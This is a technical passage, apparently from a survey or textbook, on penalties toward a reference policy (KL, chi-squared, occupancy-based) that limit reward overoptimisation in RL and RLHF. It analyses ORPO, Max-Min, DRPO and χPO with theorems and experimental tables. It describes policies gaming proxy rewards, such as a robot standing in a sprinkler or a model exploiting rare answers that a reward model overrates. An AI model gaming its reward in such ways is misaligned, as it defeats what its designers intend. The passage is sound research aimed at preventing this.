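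Penalising the difference between the two policies' action probabilities at each step is easier, since both policies output those probabilities. But small changes in action can add up. In a simulated diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Theorem A.5 generalises this to any penalty that is an increasing function of an average f-divergence between action distributions, where the average is over the trained policy's steps. For every such penalty and every correlation below 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised proxy objective but has less true reward than the reference policy.

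The proof uses an environment with four states. Two give the proxy the required correlation, and the other two, A and B, produce the failure. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B, and the proxy reward is the reverse. At each step in A, the agent can stay or move permanently to B. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of moving from A to B. This policy then spends 5% of its discounted time in each of A and B.

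A policy that moves with a 2% chance instead raises the average proxy reward by 0.033 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. The average KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.00013 nats per step, so a KL penalty would need a coefficient of about 250 to cancel the proxy gain. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the chance of moving shrinks with it, the coefficient needed grows without limit. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.011, so the penalty in Theorem 5.1 is 0.063, almost twice the proxy gain.

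The failure depends on averaging the action divergences over steps. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is at most the discounted sum of these divergences, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times their average. An action penalty can therefore work if its coefficient grows with the length of the task, but no fixed coefficient is safe for tasks of every length.

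In single-turn RLHF, every f-divergence is the same whether computed from action distributions or occupancy measures (Lemma A.6). The prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and both policies receive the same prompts. The prompt's probability therefore cancels from the ratio of the occupancy measures, leaving the ratio of the policies' response probabilities. For KL divergence, the equality also holds when each token is a separate action, if one sums the tokens' divergences (Lemma A.7).

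Chi-squared divergences don't add up across tokens in this way, because the average density ratios multiply. If each of 200 independent tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.05, the divergence of the whole response is $1.05^{200}-1$, or about 17,000, while the sum over tokens is only 10. An engineer who wants the guarantee in Theorem 5.1 must therefore penalise the density ratio of complete responses.

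Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to differ once developers train language models on long conversations and tool use. For KL divergence, whether they differ depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, only one sequence of the model's actions leads to each state, and the probabilities of users' replies and tool outputs cancel from the density ratio. The summed action divergence then still equals the occupancy divergence. If the state is, for example, the contents of a database, many transcripts can lead to the same state, and the occupancy divergence can be smaller than the summed action divergence.

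## KL and chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning practice

The theorems assume the divergence is known. In a training run, engineers have to estimate it from sampled responses, and the optimiser needs the penalty's gradient as well as its value.

### Estimating a divergence from samples

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the log-ratio $\log w$ of a sampled response is easy to calculate. For each token, we subtract its log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the trained policy, then sum the differences. Averaging the log-ratio over responses from the trained policy gives an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. But a single response can have a negative log-ratio, and when the two policies are close, the noise in a single-response estimate is much larger than the divergence.

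A common low-variance variant is

$$\log w + \frac{1}{w} - 1.$$

The extra terms, $1/w - 1$, leave the average unchanged because $1/w$ averages 1 under the trained policy (provided that this policy can still produce every response the reference policy can). They also make the estimate non-negative for every response. For chi-squared divergence, the basic estimate is the average of $w-1$. *Correlated Proxies* adds the same terms to get $w + 1/w - 2$, and credits John Schulman with the observation that such estimates have low variance.

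Whether the variance is low depends on the divergence. Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed and training tilts the reference policy exponentially. The log-ratio is then normally distributed under the trained policy, with a mean equal to the KL divergence and a variance of twice that. The table shows how many responses each estimate needs for a standard error of 10%.

| KL (nats) | KL from $\log w$ | KL from the low-variance variant | Chi-squared from $w-1$ |
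|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 40,000 | 200 | 10,200 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 290 | 430 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,200 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 20 | 490 million | 49 billion |

When the KL divergence exceeds about 0.63 nats, the "low-variance" estimator is noisier than the plain log-ratio because $1/w$ is occasionally very large. Engineers can avoid this by applying the estimator to each token and summing the results, which still gives the KL divergence on average. For example, a divergence of 10 nats over 200 tokens averages 0.05 nats per token, well below the 0.63-nat threshold.

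Chi-squared divergence doesn't add up across tokens, so estimating it requires the probability ratio of the whole response. If 200 independent token log-ratios each have a standard deviation of 0.3, their sum has a standard deviation of 4.2. A response whose log-ratio is one standard deviation above the average then has a ratio about 70 times the typical one. A sample can easily miss the few responses that dominate the average.

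Capping the ratio reduces this noise, but it also caps the penalty on the responses that the penalty is meant to discourage. Suppose the reward model that overrates one response in 10,000 by 100 gives every other response a proxy reward of zero. With a KL coefficient of 20, the best policy produces the overrated response 1.5% of the time. If the log-ratio is capped at 3, the penalty on any response can't exceed 60, so the overrated response is always worth at least 40 after the penalty, and the best policy produces it about 95% of the time.

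### Which divergence the gradient reduces

An estimate of the penalty can have the right average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Engineers commonly either subtract the estimate from each response's reward, where the algorithm treats it as a fixed score, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly, holding the sampled responses fixed.

The gradient of the KL divergence is

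$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w\,\nabla\log\pi] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi].$$

The last term is zero because probabilities add up to one. A policy-gradient algorithm computes the remaining term when $\log w$ is part of the reward, so the reward $\hat r-\beta\log w$ that Stiennon and colleagues used gives the correct gradient. Differentiating $\log w$ in the loss gives only the last term, so that penalty has no effect on average.

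The same calculation gives these results for the other estimates. The last two columns show the quantity whose gradient the penalty contributes, on average, to the first update on a fresh batch.

| Estimate | Average value | Subtracted from the reward | Differentiated in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log w$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ | Nothing |
| $\log w + 1/w - 1$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ |
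| $w + 1/w - 2$ | $\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ | $\tfrac12\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ | $\tfrac12\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ |

Subtracting the low-variance KL estimate from the reward leaves almost no penalty near the reference policy, because the effective penalty is the difference between $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which are nearly equal there. Differentiating the same estimate in the loss penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. The average of $\tfrac12(\log w)^2$ is not the KL divergence, but differentiating it in the loss gives exactly the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. Engineers can penalise chi-squared divergence correctly by subtracting $2w$ from the reward.

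The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal for rare responses. Suppose training raises a response's probability from $\exp(-100)$ to 0.05. The usual divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, is 4.8 nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is only 0.05 nats and would stay about the same however rare the response had been. The reversed divergence penalises a policy for making ordinary responses much less likely, but it does little to stop rare ones from becoming common.

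This affects how to read the language-model experiments in *Correlated Proxies*. Laidlaw and colleagues added the low-variance KL and chi-squared estimates directly to the PPO loss, and they correctly note that both have the right average. But if their code follows the published formulas, the "KL" runs penalised the reversed KL divergence, while the chi-squared runs penalised half the chi-squared divergence plus the reversed KL. In that case, the experiments don't compare chi-squared with the usual KL penalty.

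### ORPO

For policies that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to penalise the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure has no direct formula, so their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates the ratio of the two measures with a second neural network, a discriminator.

The discriminator learns to tell whether a state and action came from the trained policy or the reference policy. It outputs a number $d(s,a)$ and minimises

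$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+\exp(-d))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\big[\log(1+\exp(d))\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero for each state and action gives $\exp(d) = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$, so a perfect discriminator outputs the log-ratio of the occupancy measures. The average of $\exp(d)-1$ under the trained policy then estimates the chi-squared divergence, $\hat\chi^2$. In each iteration, ORPO collects behaviour from both policies, updates the discriminator, and runs PPO with the adjusted reward

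$$\hat r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\exp(d(s,a)).$$

With an accurate discriminator, this gives the correct gradient for the penalty $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ in Theorem 5.1. The KL version subtracts $\lambda d(s,a)$ instead, which is also correct. The problem with the loss terms in the language-model runs therefore doesn't affect ORPO.

In the rare-response example, suppose the faulty response has a density ratio of 500 and the true reward has standard deviation 1. Then $\lambda$ is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 24.9. The penalty in the adjusted reward is 100.2 on the faulty response and 0.2 on the others, and this difference of 100 exactly cancels the error.

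In practice, ORPO clips this penalty term to a fixed range because the exponential sometimes becomes large enough to cause numerical errors. Without clipping, training crashed. ORPO also discards the top and bottom 1% of values when it estimates $\hat\chi^2$. If the clip in the example were at 10, the faulty response would keep an advantage of about 90. Making the range ten times wider or narrower hardly changed the results in the four simulated environments, but those tests don't show what would happen with a much rarer and larger error.

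### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic and diabetes simulators described earlier and on three other tasks. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the lockdown level, and the proxy reward omits the political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The last task is RLHF with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model.

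They ran every setting with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward for the best penalty coefficient. In RLHF, the gold reward is used as the true reward. For the occupancy penalties, the table shows the better of the state-only and state-action versions.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
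| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | 7.07 | Same as actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | 9.17 | Same as actions |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not run |

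Penalising occupancy instead of actions made a large difference in the glucose and tomato tasks. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, action penalties brought essentially no improvement over the reference policy. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less, and chi-squared was far better only in the tomato task. In the pandemic task, KL gave the best result, with a median of −10.24 and a standard deviation of 0.54 across seeds, compared with −10.68 and 0.15 for chi-squared.

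The tomato result calls for cautious interpretation because its reference policy was trained on the true reward, with random actions added 10% of the time. Staying close to that policy therefore gave the robot a lot of information about the true reward. This may be why the chi-squared policy did better than one trained on the true reward.

In all four simulators, the best chi-squared coefficient for the occupancy penalty was 0.2 times the proxy reward's standard deviation. The recommended coefficient under Theorem 5.1 is 0.2 times the standard deviation for a correlation of 0.98 and 0.71 times for a correlation of 0.7. Laidlaw and colleagues chose coefficients using the true reward, so these results show what each penalty can achieve with ideal tuning.

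In theory, if the coefficient equals the proxy's full standard deviation, the best policy for the penalised objective can't be worse than the reference policy, whatever the correlation. But in the glucose task, the state-action penalty with that coefficient gave −113,300, worse than the reference policy's −72,600. Because the theorem is correct, the algorithm must have failed to maximise the objective.

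In RLHF, the gold reward was $16.94\pm0.07$ with the chi-squared penalty and $16.81\pm0.27$ with the KL penalty. The difference of 0.13 is small next to the spread of the KL runs, and five seeds are too few to tell which penalty typically does better. But the chi-squared penalty was much less sensitive to its coefficient. Its median reward was above the reference policy's at five of the nine coefficients, which span a factor of 100. With the KL penalty, the median was above the reference policy's at only two neighbouring coefficients, 0.025 and 0.08. The "KL" penalty was probably the reversed divergence, so the usual KL penalty may not share this sensitivity.

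The team also had GPT-4o mini compare the trained policies' answers with the reference policy's. The chi-squared policies won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons, with a median of 52.8%. The KL policies had a median of 51.5%, but one won only 11.9%. If these are the same five policies whose gold rewards had a standard deviation of 0.27, that policy's gold reward must have been at least about 16.1. In that case, the gold reward model gave it nearly the same score as the reference policy, even though GPT-4o mini rated its answers far worse.

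### Training against the worst compatible reward

Liu and colleagues turned their worst-case bound into a training method, which they call Max-Min. Instead of trusting one proxy, it trains the policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy. For a policy with density ratio $w$ and a proxy gain of $m$ standard deviations, that reward is

$$z^* = \rho\hat z - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\frac{w-1-m\hat z}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}},$$

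where $\hat z$ is the standardised proxy reward. The fraction is the part of the density ratio that the proxy doesn't explain, scaled to have variance 1. The worst true reward therefore agrees with the proxy as far as the correlation requires, and otherwise punishes whatever the policy does more often than the reference policy.

The policy's worst-case reward changes as the policy does, so Max-Min re-estimates the density ratio at each iteration with a discriminator like ORPO's. Liu and colleagues argue that ORPO trains its discriminator too little and so underestimates ratios on behaviour the reference policy rarely shows, and they gave theirs many more updates. Estimating the ratio still takes a lot of data, because their error bound shrinks at best with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many samples.

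They compared Max-Min with ORPO in the same five environments, again with five seeds. The worst-case columns show the average reward under the worst compatible true reward, in standard deviations above or below the reference policy.

| Task | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
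| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, but a lower true reward in three of them, including RLHF. In RLHF, it still did better than an ensemble of reward models, which reached a gold reward of 16.12. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO a better-trained discriminator, its worst case improved in all four simulators. Its true reward improved in the pandemic and glucose tasks but fell in the other two.

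All the worst-case figures in the table are negative, while the reference policy's worst case is zero, so Max-Min's objective would rank the reference policy above every policy in the table. The method improved the true reward because the true reward was much more favourable to its policies than the worst-case reward.

The results are more worrying at a low assumed correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, where Max-Min did worse than the reference policy in all four simulators. Its true reward was 0.13 in the tomato task, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy, and −169,300 in the glucose task, compared with −79,700. At this correlation, the penalty has about ten times the weight of the proxy gain, so the policy should stay close to the reference. One plausible cause is that a heavy penalty also magnifies errors in the discriminator's estimate of the density ratio, so the policy ends up optimising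 those errors.

Choosing $\rho$ is difficult too. In the glucose task, Liu and colleagues selected $\rho = 0.9$ by its worst-case reward, but it gave a true reward of −48,200, compared with −33,300 for $\rho = 0.8$. They suggest that, if some true rewards are available, one could estimate the correlation with a confidence interval and train with the lower end of that interval.

Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards, and the worst case became positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When the evaluation used the true reward's features, including political cost, which the pandemic proxy leaves out, the figures fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic.

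### Trust regions around a recent policy

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually also use a trust region, a constraint that is easy to confuse with a penalty toward the reference policy. The trust region keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy, which is the recent version that generated the current batch of responses. A large update based on that batch is unreliable because the batch provides little information about how a very different policy would perform.

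PPO enforces its trust region by clipping. If a token's probability has changed by more than about 20% since the batch was generated, PPO zeroes any gradient that would push it further. But the trust region moves with the policy, so it doesn't limit the total distance from the reference policy. With normally distributed rewards, 100 updates of 0.01 nats each in the same direction produce a policy 100 nats from where it started.

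Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, study which divergence a trust region should use. An existing method, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), replaces PPO's clipping with a penalty on $(\rho_t-1)^2$, where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The average of this square is the chi-squared divergence between the two token distributions, except that SPO gives more weight to tokens from responses that scored far from the average. When an update moves a token's probability away from the behaviour policy, SPO multiplies its gradient by

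$$1 - \frac{|\rho_t-1|}{\epsilon},$$

which becomes negative outside the trust region and pulls the policy back.

This multiplier has no lower limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 gets a multiplier of −494, although the change moves only about 0.001 of the total probability. Low-probability tokens are not unusual, as Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from one 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

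Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO) uses the absolute change in probability instead of the ratio. With a threshold of 0.15, the rare token's multiplier is 0.99, so its probability can keep rising. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 gets a multiplier of −0.27, compared with 0.04 under SPO.

Yao and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on the AIME, a US competition. Across six settings, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods. SPO and GRPO, which both use ratios, were often unstable, especially with low-precision arithmetic. Removing the trust region sometimes worked well, but accuracy dropped during training in three of the six settings, in one case from 25% to 17%. DRPO also did better than KL and total variation penalties. Those penalties also measured distance from the behaviour policy,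 so the result doesn't apply to KL penalties toward a reference policy.

These results are also compatible with the case for chi-squared penalties against overoptimisation. A chi-squared penalty reacts strongly to rare responses, which is useful when the reward model may be wrong about them. In a trust region, the same sensitivity mostly adds noise to the gradient. DRPO's threshold would let a token's probability rise from 0.00001 to 0.15, a 15,000-fold increase, before its gradient reversed. That may be fine for stable training, but it does not protect against a faulty reward on rare text.

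### Rewards that a program can check

Lambert's textbook describes a KL penalty toward the reference policy as still the usual choice with learned reward models. Practice differs for problems with checkable answers, as in the main experiments by Yao and colleagues, which use about 13,000 mathematics problems and a program that checks each answer. None of the five objectives in these experiments includes a reference policy, so only the trust region limits how far the policy moves.

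The decomposition of true reward explains why this can work. If the program scores every answer correctly, and a correct answer is all the designers want, the reward error is zero everywhere. The average error then stays at zero however far the policy moves, so all of the proxy gain is true gain and there is no reward error for a penalty toward the reference policy to limit.

The penalty can also prevent the model from learning to solve hard problems. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the optimal KL-penalised policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by $\exp(1/\beta)$. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy solves it 2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. Dropping the penalty removes the need to tune $\beta$.

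By the same calculation, a KL penalty weak enough to let the policy learn a one-in-a-million solution also lets it learn an equally rare wrong answer that the checking program wrongly accepts. Because the penalty can't block one without blocking the other, improving the program is a more direct remedy than tuning the penalty for checkable tasks. A program that checks only the final answer also does not assess other qualities of the response, such as whether a person can follow the reasoning. If designers care about those qualities, the reward error is no longer zero, and there is again a reason to stay near the reference policy.

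## Chi-squared regularisation when the preference data are limited

Unlike a program that can check every answer correctly, a learned reward model is limited by the comparisons it was trained on. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat overoptimisation as a problem of limited data. In their setting, an engineer has only a fixed set of $n$ comparisons between responses from the reference policy. The fitted reward is accurate where the reference policy puts most of its probability, but it may be badly wrong elsewhere.

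### Coverage and pessimism

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so we can measure a reward model's accuracy by how well it predicts those differences. Draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt from the reference policy, and define

$$e^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_0}\big[(\varepsilon(y)-\varepsilon(y'))^2\big].$$

With one prompt, $e^2$ is twice the variance of the reward error. Now suppose $y$ comes from another policy $\pi$. Reweighting by the density ratio and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

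$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_0}\big|\varepsilon(y)-\varepsilon(y')\big| \le e\sqrt{C(\pi)}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = 1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

The shift in average error is at most the left-hand side. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is low when the reference data cover $\pi$ well. It equals 1 for the reference policy and $1/p$ for a policy that always gives the same response, where $p$ is the probability of that response under the reference policy. If $e = 0.1$, the average error can shift by at most 0.14 when $p = 0.5$ and by at most 10 when $p = 0.0001$.

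This is the chi-squared inequality again. The correlation theorem requires measuring a correlation, but here statistical theory can bound $e$ in advance, because $e$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ under suitable assumptions.

Pessimism means choosing a policy by a lower estimate of its reward. Here the lower estimate is the proxy gain minus $e\sqrt{C(\pi)}$, which can't exceed the true gain. A chi-squared penalty has nearly the same effect. Let $\hat\pi$ maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)$, and let $\pi^*$ be any policy we would like to compete with. The penalised score of $\hat\pi$ is at least that of $\pi^*$, and each policy's proxy gain differs from its true gain by at most $e\sqrt C$. Therefore

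$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \le e\sqrt{C(\pi^*)} + \frac{\beta}{2}C(\pi^*) + \Big(e\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}-\frac{\beta}{2}C(\hat\pi)\Big).$$

The bracket is at most $e^2/(2\beta)$, however large $C(\hat\pi)$ is. Setting $\beta = e/\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$ makes the whole bound $2e\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$. For example, if $e = 0.1$ and $C(\pi^*) = 4$, the trained policy's true reward is at most 0.4 below that of $\pi^*$.

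With the chi-squared penalty, the data need to cover only the comparison policy $\pi^*$. Without a penalty, the term $e\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}$ would remain, and the data would have to cover every policy that training might choose. A KL penalty doesn't reliably cancel that term, because a small KL divergence does not bound the coverage coefficient $C(\hat\pi)$.

### From DPO to χPO

An engineer could fit a reward model and then optimise it with a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues prefer to train the policy directly on the comparisons, as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does. As described earlier, DPO puts $\beta\log w$ in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. Taking logarithms of the exponential tilt shows why this works:

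$$r(x,y) = \beta\log w(y) + \beta\log Z_\beta(x).$$

Nobody can compute the last term for a language model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels out of the loss.

According to Huang and colleagues, Chaoqi Wang and others extended this derivation to other f-divergences in 2023. If the penalty is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f(w)]$, the optimal policy satisfies $r = \beta f'(w)$ plus a constant for each prompt, so $f'(w)$ replaces $\log w$ in the loss. The derivation requires the optimal policy to give every response positive probability. Chi-squared divergence does not meet this condition because its optimal policy gives low-scoring responses zero probability.

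Huang and colleagues get round this by adding a KL term. Their method, χPO, corresponds to the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\Big(\tfrac12\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\Big).$$

(They define chi-squared divergence as half the quantity used here, so the factor of one half doesn't appear in their version.) The function is $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2+w\log w$, and its derivative is $\phi(w) = w+\log w$. As $w$ approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, which keeps every probability positive. The loss for one comparison is

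$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[w(y_c)+\log w(y_c)]-\beta[w(y_r)+\log w(y_r)]\big).$$

The method adds only the term $\beta[w(y_c)-w(y_r)]$ to the DPO loss, and it clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to a range set by the largest possible reward.

The earlier example with three responses A, B and C shows what the new term does. The comparisons favour A and B equally often and never include C. Suppose C has a reference probability of 0.0001 and training raises C's probability to 0.98, leaving 0.01 each for A and B. This policy still minimises both the DPO and χPO losses. With $\beta = 0.05$, the DPO formula implies that C's reward is 0.65 higher than A's, while the χPO formula implies that it is 491 higher. If we know that rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can rule out the policy under χPO but not under DPO. The protection therefore requires both the new formula and a limit on rewards.

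If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy's density ratio is at most $1+R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty and at most $\exp(R/\beta)$ under the KL penalty. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 21 under the mixed penalty and about 485 million under KL.

Some alternatives to KL are less strict on rare responses. The derivative $f'(w)$ is $-1/w$ for the reversed KL divergence and $\log(2w/(1+w))$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both level off as $w$ grows, so a policy can multiply a rare response's probability by any factor while the implied reward rises by less than $\beta$.

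### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the χPO policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \lesssim V\exp(2R)\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)L}{n}} + \beta\,C(\pi^*) + \frac{V^2\exp(4R)L}{\beta n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

for every comparison policy $\pi^*$ at once. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, and $V$ is the largest difference between two implied rewards. The three terms match those of the earlier derivation, with $V\exp(2R)\sqrt{L/n}$ in place of $e$. With the best $\beta$, the shortfall is proportional to $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/n}$, so a comparison policy with four times the coverage coefficient requires four times as many comparisons.

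The proof needs one extra step because χPO never fits a separate reward model. Any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for the mixed objective under its own implied reward, $\beta\phi(w)$. Minimising the loss therefore both fits a reward and solves the penalised problem.

The theorem assumes that both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the true reward lies between 0 and $R$. It also assumes that training finds the best policy in the class. The most restrictive assumption is probably realisability, which means the class contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. In effect, the model must be able to represent the true reward exactly, up to a constant for each prompt.

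The realisability assumption excludes errors that more data can't fix, such as the part of $e$ that never shrinks when the model is too small to represent the true reward. In the theorem, any bias that labellers share is also part of the true reward. χPO therefore guards against having too few comparisons, but not against systematically wrong ones.

The constants are also very large. For $R = 5$, the factor $\exp(2R)$ is about 22,000. This factor appears because a much worse answer almost never wins a comparison, so the labels contain little information about how much worse it is. The theorem shows how the error depends on coverage and data, but an engineer couldn't use it to calculate how many comparisons to buy.

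Choosing $\beta$ is difficult too, because the best value depends on $C(\pi^*)$, which nobody knows in advance. If $\beta$ is chosen without knowing $C(\pi^*)$, the shortfall is proportional to $C(\pi^*)$ rather than to its square root.

Huang and colleagues also analyse ordinary RLHF with a separate reward model and a chi-squared penalty. They replace $w$ in the penalty with $w/(1+\eta w)$, which can't exceed $1/\eta$, and this removes the dependence on $V$. Capping the ratio can make a penalty ineffective, as in an earlier example. Here, however, $\eta$ is at most $\beta/(8R)$, so the penalty on a single response can reach at least $8R$, which is more than any reward could offset.

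Guarantees of this kind require the Bradley–Terry assumption. Without it, people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function would fit their choices. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which a best policy has a density ratio of at most 2, but every algorithm still falls short by a fixed amount on one of them, however many comparisons it has.

### A case where every KL penalty does badly

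To show that DPO has no comparable guarantee, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with two equally common prompts. On both, the reference policy gives a standard answer half the time, each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, and a fourth answer the rest of the time. On the first prompt, the standard answer has a small reward of $\log 2/(2\log n)$ and the others have zero reward. On the second, the standard answer has a reward of 0.5, one rare answer has a reward of 1, and the others have zero reward. The learner knows all this except which rare answer has the reward of 1.

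With probability about 37%, none of the $n$ comparisons for the second prompt includes a rare answer. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. Always giving the standard answer would still be a good policy, with a coverage coefficient of only 2. For $n = 1{,}000$, that policy earns 0.275 on average, and the table shows how far below this each method falls when it picks the wrong possibility.

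| β | DPO shortfall | χPO shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.246 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.007 |

With a small $\beta$, DPO gives the worthless rare answer almost every time on the second prompt. A large $\beta$ prevents this, but the policy then gains little on the first prompt, where the standard answer is only slightly better than the others. χPO can use a small $\beta$ without often producing the rare answer. The difference between the two methods grows with more data. With a million comparisons and the best $\beta$ for each method, DPO's shortfall is about 0.006 and χPO's is about 0.00003.

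At $\beta = 0.05$, DPO also lowers the probability of the standard answer on the second prompt from 50% to 4%, although that answer beats every other answer in the data. χPO raises it to 99%. Researchers have often seen DPO reduce the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this example shows one possible mechanism.

The construction proves that DPO can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that typical preference data resemble the construction. At $\beta = 0.15$, DPO does better than χPO because the same coefficient gives DPO a weaker penalty.

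### When coverage drops out

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that a chi-squared penalty can make coverage irrelevant when success is measured by the penalised objective. This does not contradict the guarantee above, which is about true reward alone.

The chi-squared case is easy to derive. The objective $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is quadratic in the density ratio. If no response is cut off, the optimal ratio is $1+(r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r])/\beta$, so an error in the reward changes the ratio in direct proportion. Optimising $\hat r$ instead of $r$ then lowers the objective by exactly

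$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(\varepsilon)}{2\beta},$$

and by at most this amount if some responses are cut off. Only the error on the reference policy's own responses matters. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for every $f$ whose second derivative stays above some positive number, and they need no pessimistic adjustment to the fitted reward.

For KL, $f''(w) = 1/w$ approaches zero as $w$ grows, so errors on rare responses can have large effects. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the optimal policy's largest density ratio. To achieve a guarantee based on the optimal policy's coverage alone, they use explicit pessimism, lowering each estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty.

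Coverage returns once we remove the penalty from the measure of success. The shortfall in true reward relative to $\pi^*$ is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(\varepsilon)}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_0).$$

The first term is the performance lost to reward errors, and the second is the performance lost by staying closer to the reference policy than $\pi^*$ does. A very large $\beta$ makes the first term negligible, but only because the policy hardly changes.

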